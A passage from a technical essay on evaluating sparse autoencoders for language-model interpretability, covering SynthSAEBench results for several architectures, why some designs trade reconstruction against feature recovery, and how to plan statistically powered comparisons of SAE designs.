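| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.860 | 0.746 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.753 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.743 |
| Standard L1 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.765 | 0.578 | 0.583 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.835 | 0.444 | 0.675 |

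At an L0 of 25, Matryoshka SAEs recover the features best but reconstruct worse than every other design except L1 SAEs. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct best but have the lowest F1. Ranking the designs by explained variance would therefore put Matching Pursuit first and Matryoshka fourth.

The Matryoshka lead depends heavily on L0. Lowering L0 from 25 to 20 shrinks its F1 advantage over BatchTopK from 0.15 to 0.04 and puts BatchTopK slightly ahead on MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the better results of some designs at 20 to absorption, and the drop in Matryoshka performance at low L0 to latents that almost never fire. Absorption reduces the number of active latents an SAE needs, so if it has to use 25, some will probably fire where they shouldn't. It is fairer to compare each design at its best L0, since users can choose the L0 that suits their SAE. The table then gives an F1 of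 0.88 for Matryoshka and at least 0.82 for BatchTopK.

No design comes close to an MCC of 1, and ordinary training may not be able to reach it at this width. In a discussion of later work on the benchmark, Chanin described training only a decoder with 4,096 latents, using the true feature strengths, which gave an MCC of about 0.87. The likely cause is hedging, where the decoder directions shift towards the 12,288 features that have no latent.

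Linear classifiers provide a more demanding comparison for F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one for each of the 4,096 most common features and reached an average F1 of 0.974. Unlike an SAE, the classifiers had correct labels and a threshold tuned for each feature. Their result still shows that the activations contain enough information for a linear readout to detect nearly every firing, so interference destroying the signal cannot explain an SAE's low F1.

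### Why the seeds hardly matter

The spread between seeds is too small to see on most of the published plots. The standard deviation of F1 across five training runs is between 0.001 and 0.004 for every design in the table, while the designs differ by up to 0.43.

Averaging explains much of this. F1 and MCC cover all 4,096 latents, whereas k-sparse probing with one latent tests at most 35. If each latent's F1 varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the others, the average over 4,096 latents has a standard deviation of 0.2/√4,096, or 0.003, which is about what the experiments found. For an average over 35 latents, it would be 0.034. Evaluation adds little noise because the software can generate half a million fresh activations with exact labels and never has to train a classifier.

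Runs can learn different latents even when the spread in their scores is small, as with reconstruction scores. The runs also share one generator, with the same directions, trees and firing rates, so the spread does not measure how much the scores would change under other plausible settings.

This precision makes very small differences visible. BatchTopK and JumpReLU have the same F1 to three decimal places at an L0 of 25. At an L0 of 20, JumpReLU leads by 0.006 on F1, about three standard errors, and BatchTopK leads by 0.009 on MCC, about twelve. Both gaps are probably real on this data, but they may reflect the training recipe more than the architecture. JumpReLU SAEs left about 200 latents dead with their usual settings, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the initial thresholds, the initial decoder lengths and the auxiliary loss. Another adjustment could easily move a score by 0.01.

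### How Matching Pursuit exploits overlap

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how overlap affects each design by keeping the 16,384 features and varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every design except Matching Pursuit. Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose, but its MCC and F1 fell, meaning that it reconstructed the data better with worse latents.

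A likely reason is that Matching Pursuit picks each new latent to fit what the earlier ones left over. Once it has accounted for the features that have latents, the remainder consists mostly of features without latents and of earlier errors. Some latent will still overlap with that remainder by chance, and subtracting it will reduce the reconstruction error.

If such a pick has a cosine similarity of s to the remainder, removing its direction reduces the squared error by a fraction s². For a random remainder, the best of 4,096 random latents has a similarity of about 0.10 in 1,536 dimensions, 0.14 in 768 and 0.24 in 256, so one wasted pick removes about 1%, 2% or 6% of the remaining squared error. Ten such picks would remove roughly a tenth of it in 1,536 dimensions and over 40% in 256, and all ten would count as false firings in F1. Training then adjusts the latents' directions to make these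 picks more useful, which would pull those directions away from the true features.

An ordinary encoder can't do this as easily, because it computes every latent from the original activation in one step, without using what is left over. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this is why the simple linear encoder has been so hard to beat, despite its known theoretical limits. They infer the mechanism from the fact that explained variance and recovery move in opposite directions. A more direct check would measure how much of the extra explained variance comes from latents that fire without their features.

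The Matching Pursuit SAEs in these experiments always pick the full number of latents, even for activations with few features, so stopping early might help. It made little difference on Gemma-2-2B, where all the versions in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, with and without early stopping, had good reconstruction but poor probing results. They also scored much worse than ordinary SAEs on absorption, which Matching Pursuit was meant to reduce.

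SynthSAEBench-16k contains little of the structure that Matching Pursuit was designed for. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) used images of handwritten digits to argue that ordinary SAEs rely on features being nearly perpendicular, and that Matching Pursuit can extract correlated features which those SAEs miss. All directions in SynthSAEBench-16k are nearly perpendicular, so "retriever" and "poodle" would overlap no more than any two unrelated features. The benchmark therefore satisfies the assumption that ordinary SAEs need. The results on Gemma are better evidence against Matching Pursuit, because nobody chose that model's geometry.

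### Does failure here predict failure on a language model?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark in their conference abstract as a "controlled lower-bound test". They write that designs that fail when every feature is a direction "have little hope on real LLMs". Such designs should also fail on language models if those models are harder than the synthetic data.

The synthetic data are certainly easier in some ways, since each feature is exactly one direction, strengths add, and training data never run out. But interference between features could make them harder. The generator assigns directions without regard to which features fire together, whereas a trained network might learn perpendicular directions for features that often occur together, which would reduce interference. Gemma-2-2B also has 2,304 dimensions, three times as many as the generator. With random directions and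 the same number of active features at the same strengths, its interference would be smaller by a factor of √3. Nobody knows whether Gemma has the same number of active features, so its interference could be larger or smaller than the generator's.

A poor score therefore counts against a design only if its cause is also present in language models. The ablations help identify the cause, because a researcher can reduce the overlap or the correlations and see whether the failure goes away. There is also no agreed score below which a design fails. Standard L1 SAEs have the lowest MCC in the table, below Matching Pursuit, and no design recovers every feature. In practice the test compares designs with each other, and that comparison depends more on the generator's settings than a pass-or-fail result would.

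### Features that are not directions

*From Flat to Hierarchical* collects findings that suggest many features in language models are not single directions. If so, a design suited to those features could do worse than other designs on SynthSAEBench but better on a language model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that linearity may not hold for all concepts, but they conclude that the bottleneck lies in SAE architectures and their training, not in the representation hypothesis. SAEs fail even on the synthetic data, where features are directions, so those failures cannot be explained by saying that features are not really directions, as people often do for SAE failures on language models.

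The first half of that reply is sound, because the experiments show that current SAEs can fail even without nonlinear features. But on a language model, SAEs could fail for both reasons at once, and an experiment that excludes nonlinear features can't measure how much they contribute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to build generators under other hypotheses, including one in which a feature spans a curved surface. They expect evaluation to be difficult in that case, presumably because a latent would no longer have a single direction to match.

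### Settings that nobody can measure

The generator's settings include how many features there are, how much they overlap, how strongly they correlate and how their hierarchy is shaped. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that nobody knows the right values for a language model, and that real networks may contain phenomena they have not thought to include. They chose the average length of the activations to resemble that of a layer of Pythia-160M, but many combinations of settings would give the same length.

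Their main reply is a set of ablations in which they varied the firing rates, the spread of firing strengths, the overlap, the correlations and the shape of the trees. For firing rates, strengths and tree shape, they report broadly the same pattern, with Matryoshka best at recovery and Matching Pursuit best at reconstruction. A wider spread of strengths raised MCC but lowered F1 for every design. Strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak ones are lost in the interference.

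The ablation on correlations found only mild effects, but it did not test strong correlations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the scale of the random numbers in F from 0 to 0.25 (the standard setting is 0.1). Their procedure shrinks the whole matrix whenever any feature's correlations would exceed what a valid matrix allows. With 16,384 features, this should happen at a scale of about 0.13, and all larger scales then produce correlations of the same typical size, about 0.08.

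They also argue that 16,384 features are enough, because overlap grows slowly with the number of features. The corrected formula supports this, since going from 16,384 features to a million in 768 dimensions raises the estimated overlap only from 0.16 to 0.19. But interference depends more on how many features are active at once, which is as uncertain as the total number of features.

### A hierarchy that suits Matryoshka SAEs

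Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to handle hierarchies, were the clear winners. Two thirds of the benchmark's features belong to trees, but the share is higher among the common features. According to Chanin's later description of the layout, the tree features come first in order of frequency, and the 5,504 independent features are all in the rare tail. The 4,096 most common features consist of 128 roots, 512 children, 2,048 grandchildren and 1,408 great-grandchildren, so every feature that an SAE of the recommended width can be expected to learn is part of a tree.

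The group sizes of the Matryoshka SAEs also suited the data. Their nested groups contained the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three numbers equal the sizes of the first three levels of the trees. The groups are cumulative, so the later boundaries don't line up exactly, but the first group has one latent for each root, which should prevent much of the usual hedging there. The match may be a coincidence of round numbers, but someone training a Matryoshka SAE on a language model couldn't arrange such a match.

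None of the published ablations removes the hierarchy, and one makes it deeper, with two children per feature and six levels below the root. Its trees cover 16,256 of the 16,384 features and still have 128 roots, so this version keeps both advantages.

The missing experiment would need little setup, because the toolkit builds the hierarchy from a single configuration option. Training all five designs with five seeds at one L0 would take about eight hours on one GPU. A second run with group sizes that don't match the tree levels would separate the two advantages. The closest existing evidence is the test by Korznikov and colleagues on independent features. Matryoshka SAEs did no better than BatchTopK or JumpReLU in that test, though its settings differed in other ways too.

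The Matryoshka result still has value. Absorption in language-model SAEs suggests that language models contain hierarchies, so the design's ability to handle them is an advantage. But the size of its lead on SynthSAEBench depends on how much hierarchy the generator contains, and nobody knows how much a language model has.

### Known patterns and small rankings

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support their choice of settings by showing that the benchmark reproduces four findings from language models. Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs have poor latents despite good reconstruction. Supervised classifiers detect concepts better than SAE latents do, and raising L0 improves recall but lowers precision.

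The last two findings are weak support because almost any reasonable generator would produce them. A classifier trained on labels should beat an SAE trained without them, and a latent that fires more often will usually catch more true cases and more false ones. The first two findings are more informative, since a badly chosen generator could have ranked the designs differently. But both were known before the benchmark came out, and both concern large differences, such as the Matryoshka lead that Karvonen and colleagues reported.

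Most proposed improvements are much smaller, and their rankings on synthetic data can't be checked against results on language models. SynthSAEBench separates BatchTopK from JumpReLU by less than 0.01, but Karvonen and colleagues often could not tell the two apart on language models, so nobody knows whether its ranking is correct. Rankings can also change within the synthetic data, as they did when Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 100, about three times the true number of active features.

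Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a complement to tests on language models. They suggest developing a design on synthetic data, where experiments are quick and failures are easy to diagnose, and then validating it on SAEBench.

In March 2026, Chanin set Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k, and described the results in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*. Within about two days, Claude had raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the supervised classifiers, and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Its changes included a new encoder adapted from a 2010 paper. After the usual encoding step, this encoder uses the reconstruction error to correct the latents' values, with a weight of 0.3. Further correction steps raised explained variance but made the latents track the true features less well, much as Matching Pursuit does.

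On language models, the new encoder seemed to break at a weight of 0.3. At lower weights, Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise. SAEBench metrics also often disagreed, with TPP rising while SCR fell. He thought some of Claude's other changes were almost certainly improvements, such as sorting latents by firing frequency before forming the Matryoshka groups, but he could not prove it without training many more SAEs.

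Chanin suspected that Claude had fitted its design too closely to one generator. The small spread across seeds doesn't rule this out, because every seed uses the same features and settings. A commenter on the post reached an F1 of 0.989 in a similar experiment with a different method, also untested on SAEBench. Chanin planned to build a set of generators with varied properties, so that a new design would have to work on all of them before anyone tested it on a language model.

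## Planning a comparison that can detect a small gain

Suppose a researcher makes SAE design B by changing the loss of an existing design, A. B recovers more features than A on synthetic data, and the researcher wants to know whether B is also better on Gemma-2-2B, where the gain will probably be small.

### Writing down the claim

Before training anything, the researcher should write down what would count as success. The criterion might be "On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 20 to 160, B has a higher average sae-probes accuracy at k = 5 than A, and a gain below 0.01 would not matter." Sae-probes is a sensible metric because Chanin found it the most reliable of those he tested. Probing doesn't use the decoder, so the researcher should also check that B's reconstruction has not become much worse.

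A researcher who chooses the metric after seeing the results can make the gap between two architectures look larger or smaller. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the largest gap between architectures on Pythia-160M was 0.44 standard deviations, between Matryoshka and standard SAEs under simulation scoring. The same two SAEs differed by 0.10 under purity scoring and 0.01 under fuzzing. Combining all the metrics into one score would not help because the weights would be arbitrary, as Karvonen and colleagues point out.

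A claim that one architecture outperforms another should state the L0 range it covers, because rankings change with sparsity. In SAEBench, ReLU SAEs did poorly on most metrics, but those with an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores.

### Giving A and B the same chance

Karvonen and colleagues advise training both designs at several L0 values between 20 and 200. Their own targets in that range were 20, 40, 80 and 160. If a design controls sparsity through a penalty, the researcher can tune the penalty automatically during training, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did.

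Even a small mismatch in L0 can produce a difference as large as some of the improvements researchers hope to measure. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, doubling k from 32 to 64 raised explained variance by 0.03. If that increase is spread evenly over the doubling, an SAE with an L0 of 42 would have an explained variance about 0.002 higher than the same design with an L0 of 40.

Both designs should train on the same data in the same order, but one may use more compute per token. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train than ordinary ones. If B is slower, the researcher should also train a few SAEs of design A for as long as B takes, since A might match B with the extra training.

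Tuning is harder to equalise. The SAEBench team's finding about absorption in ReLU SAEs reversed when they improved the training method, and researchers usually put more effort into tuning a new design than an old one. Trying more settings also gives a design more chances to score well by luck. Suppose a researcher trains B once with each of ten settings and keeps the best score. Even if all ten are as good as A, the best will on average score 1.5 standard deviations above A's average. The researcher can avoid this bias by trying the same number of settings for each design, retraining the best of each with new seeds, and comparing only the new runs.

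### How many SAEs to train

Let σ be the standard deviation of the score between training runs of one design, and δ the smallest gain worth detecting. With n runs of each design, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The researcher wants a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ. For this, δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

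n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

The formula treats σ as known. In practice the researcher estimates it from the same runs and uses a t-test, which needs slightly more runs. The table includes the training compute, based on Chanin's figures of 3 H100-hours for an SAE trained on 300 million tokens and 12 for one trained on 1.5 billion.

| True gain | Runs per design (formula) | Runs per design (t-test) | Hours, 300M tokens | Hours, 1.5B tokens |
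|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 63 | 64 | 384 | 1,536 |
| 1σ | 16 | 17 | 102 | 408 |
| 2σ | 4 | 6 | 36 | 144 |

Sixteen runs of each design (32 SAEs in total) would take 96 hours with short training and 384 hours with long training. Three runs per design, as in Chanin's Matryoshka experiment, give an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if it is about 3σ or larger.

Card and colleagues (2020), whom Chanin cites, studied when language benchmarks' test sets are too small to give a comparison enough power. Low power also makes the gains that are detected look larger than they are. With four runs per design and a true gain of 1σ, the test detects the gain only about 22% of the time. Detection usually requires a measured gap of at least about 1.7σ, so the published gain would be far larger than the real one.

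The researcher also needs a value for σ. Chanin's published figures give the share of variance in sae-probes scores that comes from the training seed, but not the size of that variance. For k-sparse probing with one latent, Korznikov and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.026 over three runs of a BatchTopK SAE. If σ is 0.026, detecting a gain of 0.01 takes 16 × 2.6², or about 108 runs per design, which comes to about 650 hours even with short training. Explained variance had a standard deviation of 0.001 in the same runs, so two runs per design would be enough to detect a gain of 0.01 in that metric. This difference helps explain why researchers prefer to report reconstruction.

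A pilot study of five A SAEs would give a first estimate of σ on the main metric. The true σ could be up to 2.9 times the estimate, and the number of runs needed grows with the square of σ, so it is wise to plan more runs than the pilot estimate implies. The researcher should then fix the number of runs and wait for all of them to finish before testing for a difference. Testing after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first significant result would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

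### Sweeping L0 without quadrupling the cost

Sixteen runs of each design at each of four L0 values would require 128 SAEs. If the claim is about the average over the range, the researcher can instead train four SAEs of each design at each L0 and average the four gaps. Training still takes 96 hours, and the average gap has the same standard error as a gap from 16 runs of each design at a single L0, as long as σ is similar at every L0.

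With four runs per design, the comparison at any one L0 can reliably detect only a gain of about 2.4σ or larger. But the researcher can still see whether B's lead is spread over the range of L0 values or comes from just one.

Reporting a 95% confidence interval for the average gain is more useful than reporting only whether the gain is significant. With this plan, the interval extends about 0.73σ on either side of the measured gain. If σ is 0.01 and B leads by 0.001, the interval runs from about −0.006 to 0.008. That rules out the gain of 0.01 the researcher was looking for, which is worth publishing. If σ is 0.02, the same lead gives an interval from about −0.014 to 0.016, which includes both zero and 0.01, so the experiment is inconclusive.

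Shorter training can free compute for more runs. Karvonen and colleagues found that many metrics had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens, a tenth of the way through training, but they warn that small later improvements in a score may reflect large improvements in the latents. Short runs may also vary more between seeds, and a design that leads early may not lead at the end. A reasonable compromise is to run the full comparison at 300 million tokens and then check the results with a few longer runs.

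### What rescoring can add

Rescoring an SAE takes much less time than training another one. Chanin gives a formula for the smallest reliable gap when the researcher scores each of two SAEs S times and averages:

threshold = t × s√(2/S)

Here s is the standard deviation between rescores, and t comes from the t-distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. For three rescores the threshold is 2.776 × 0.816s, or 2.27s. For five it is 2.306 × 0.632s, or 1.46s.

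The text of Chanin's appendix gives 1.6s and 1.0s instead. Both figures match the formula without the √2, which accounts for the variation in both SAEs' scores. Someone using them would declare a difference between two equal SAEs about 12 to 15% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The table applies the corrected multipliers to the noise on the larger Gemma Scope SAE.

| Metric | Three rescores | Five rescores |
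|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| k-sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| Autointerp | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.048 | 0.031 |

A rise in k-sparse probing score from 0.722 to 0.745 is too small to trust when the researcher scores each SAE once, but it passes the threshold with three rescores.

This shows only that one particular B SAE scores higher than one particular A SAE. If n SAEs of each design receive m independent rescores each, the variance of the gap between the designs is:

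2 × (σ_train²/n + σ_score²/(nm))

Increasing m shrinks only the second term. Suppose σ_train is 0.006 and σ_score is 0.009. If we train one SAE of each design and score each a hundred times, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.0086, almost all of it from training. If we train ten of each and score each once, the standard deviation is 0.0048.

The best plan combines training more SAEs with scoring each one several times. For a fixed amount of compute time, the ideal number of scores per SAE is the square root of (training time/scoring time) × (σ_score²/σ_train²). Chanin's runs of k-sparse probing took 20 to 40 minutes. If scoring takes 30 minutes, training takes three hours, and the variance ratio is 2.25, the formula gives √(6 × 2.25), or about four. For sae-probes, where reseed noise is very small, one score per SAE may be enough.

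The researcher should also pair each run of A with a run of B and use a different evaluation seed for each pair. Both runs in a pair are then scored on the same texts, while the average still covers many samples of text.

Snapshots from one training run can't replace separate runs either, but averaging several late ones may be worthwhile. In Chanin's Matryoshka experiment, 66% of the variance in sae-probes scores at k = 5 was between snapshots and 9% was between training seeds. A single snapshot's score could therefore vary between runs up to nearly three times as much as the average score of nine snapshots. Scoring snapshots took Chanin an estimated 500 to 650 hours because he was studying how the metrics behave during training. A researcher comparing two designs could use most of that time to train more SAEs.

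### Thirty-four metrics and four values of L0

Suppose the researcher also computes the 34 scores that Chanin tested and compares A with B on each score at four L0 values, for a total of 136 tests. If A and B are equally good on every score, each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring B better, so B will win 3.4 tests on average. If the tests were independent, B would win at least one 97% of the time. Many of the scores are closely related, so false wins tend to come in groups, but the average is still 3.4. The researcher could report such a group as consistent evidence from several metrics.

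The main metric needs no correction if the researcher named it in advance and tests it once. For the other metrics, Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. With five tests and p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, the first two are below their thresholds of 0.01 and 0.0125, but the third is above its threshold of 0.0167.

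Correcting for multiple tests increases the number of runs needed to detect a gain. With 136 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0004, and detecting a gain of 1σ with 80% power would take 39 runs per design, compared with 23 for five secondary tests and 16 for a single test. The researcher should therefore keep one setting of each secondary metric and average it over L0. The remaining scores can go in an appendix, labelled as exploratory.

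### A published comparison: Matryoshka and BatchTopK

The comparison of Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs by Bussmann and colleagues follows much of this plan. They took BatchTopK SAEs from the SAEBench collection and trained Matryoshka SAEs of the same size, about 65,000 latents, with the same data order and settings. Both designs set L0 directly, so the sparsities match. But they trained only one Matryoshka SAE at each of five values of L0. They also chose fixed group sizes over random ones because fixed sizes scored slightly better in evaluations, and they mention no similar choice for BatchTopK.

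The BatchTopK SAE reconstructs better than the Matryoshka SAE at an L0 of 40, where it explained 72% of the variance and the Matryoshka SAE explained 70%. If explained variance varies between runs by about 0.1 percentage points, as it did for Korznikov and colleagues, the gap between the two SAEs is about 14 times the gap's standard deviation.

The absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. For chance to explain that gap, the rate would have to vary between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Variation that large is hard to reconcile with the regular trends in absorption across SAEBench. Matryoshka SAEs also needed an average of one latent per first letter, while BatchTopK SAEs needed three. These results therefore show that Matryoshka SAEs have much less absorption, at least on spelling.

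The evidence on k-sparse probing is weaker. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at all five values of L0. If the designs were equally good, one of them would win all five comparisons 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, of the time. The result suggests a real difference, but it just misses the usual 5% significance level and doesn't measure the size of the gain. It also doesn't show whether a BatchTopK SAE with 50% more training would do as well. Training four SAEs of each design at four values of L0 would give a much better estimate of the gain, and training a few BatchTopK SAEs for 50% longer would test whether the extra training time explains it.

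### Two closer variants

*a bunch of matryoshka saes* describes a public collection that includes two versions of a Matryoshka SAE for each of 25 layers of Gemma-2-2B, all with an L0 of 40. The standard version minimises squared error throughout training, while the "snap" version switches halfway through to minimising the unsquared distance between the activation and its reconstruction.

The snap version has the higher explained variance in 21 of the 25 layers. Its average lead is 0.0032, with a 95% interval of about 0.001 to 0.005 if we treat the layers as independent repeats. The gain is therefore probably real, even though a score based on squared error might be expected to favor the version trained on squared error throughout. But in layer 12, which SAEBench and Chanin both use, the standard version leads by 0.0002, so a researcher who trained one SAE of each kind on that layer would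 have seen no gain.

According to the post, there is probably not much practical difference between the two versions. Measuring explained variance precisely can't settle that, because it doesn't show whether the latents are any better. The researcher could instead score all 50 SAEs on sae-probes. By Chanin's estimate, this takes 5 to 15 minutes per SAE once the activations are stored, or 4 to 13 hours in total, with no training. Twenty-five pairs give 80% power to detect an average gain of about 0.8σ, if the gain is similar across layers.

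### Would better benchmarks make this cheaper?

Chanin suggests using more datasets with greater variety, making the classifiers inside the metrics more reliable, and choosing latents reproducibly instead of sampling them at random.

More datasets would probably help most. Researchers can estimate how many tasks a general claim requires by treating the tasks as a sample, as Miller does. If the true gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting an average gain of δ takes about 8 × (0.05/δ)² independent tasks. That is about 200 tasks for a gain of 0.01 and 800 for a gain of 0.005. With the 113 tasks in sae-probes, a researcher can reliably detect only gains of about 0.013 or more, however many SAEs they train. Related tasks add less information than independent ones, so another 90 tasks on new subjects would help more than 90 on the boroughs of New York.

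SCR and TPP would also become less noisy with more data, since they currently rely on eight pairs of concepts and ten classes. But more data would not make them valid, because it would not remove bias from the scores.

The case for better classifiers is less clear, because sae-probes differs from SAEBench's own probing in more than cross-validation. It also has more tasks and uses the latents' values at the last token instead of averaging over the text. Running the cross-validated classifier on SAEBench's original 35 tasks, with the same averaging, would isolate the effect of cross-validation. Cross-validation is unlikely to fix the main problem in SCR, because the held-out part of the training set has the same bias as the rest and can't be used to measure how much the classifier relies on the spurious signal. Averaging the SCR score over several independently trained classifiers would at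 least reduce the noise from classifier training.

Scoring the same latents in every autointerp run halved the standard deviation on the larger Gemma SAE. It helped less on GPT-2 and Llama, where the standard deviation fell from 0.003 to 0.002 and from 0.004 to 0.003. These reductions come from rescoring a single SAE. Using the method to compare two SAEs would require matching latents in both, as Chanin recognises. That is difficult because two runs of the same design may share only 30% to 42% of their latents, as Paulo and Belrose found. A test restricted to shared latents would also leave out the ones that differ between designs, and those may account for the improvement. Scoring more latents is simpler. Chanin's reseed study cost about $30 in judge-model fees, or roughly a dollar per run of 1,000 latents. For a few dollars per SAE, a researcher could score 4,000 latents and halve the sampling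 error.
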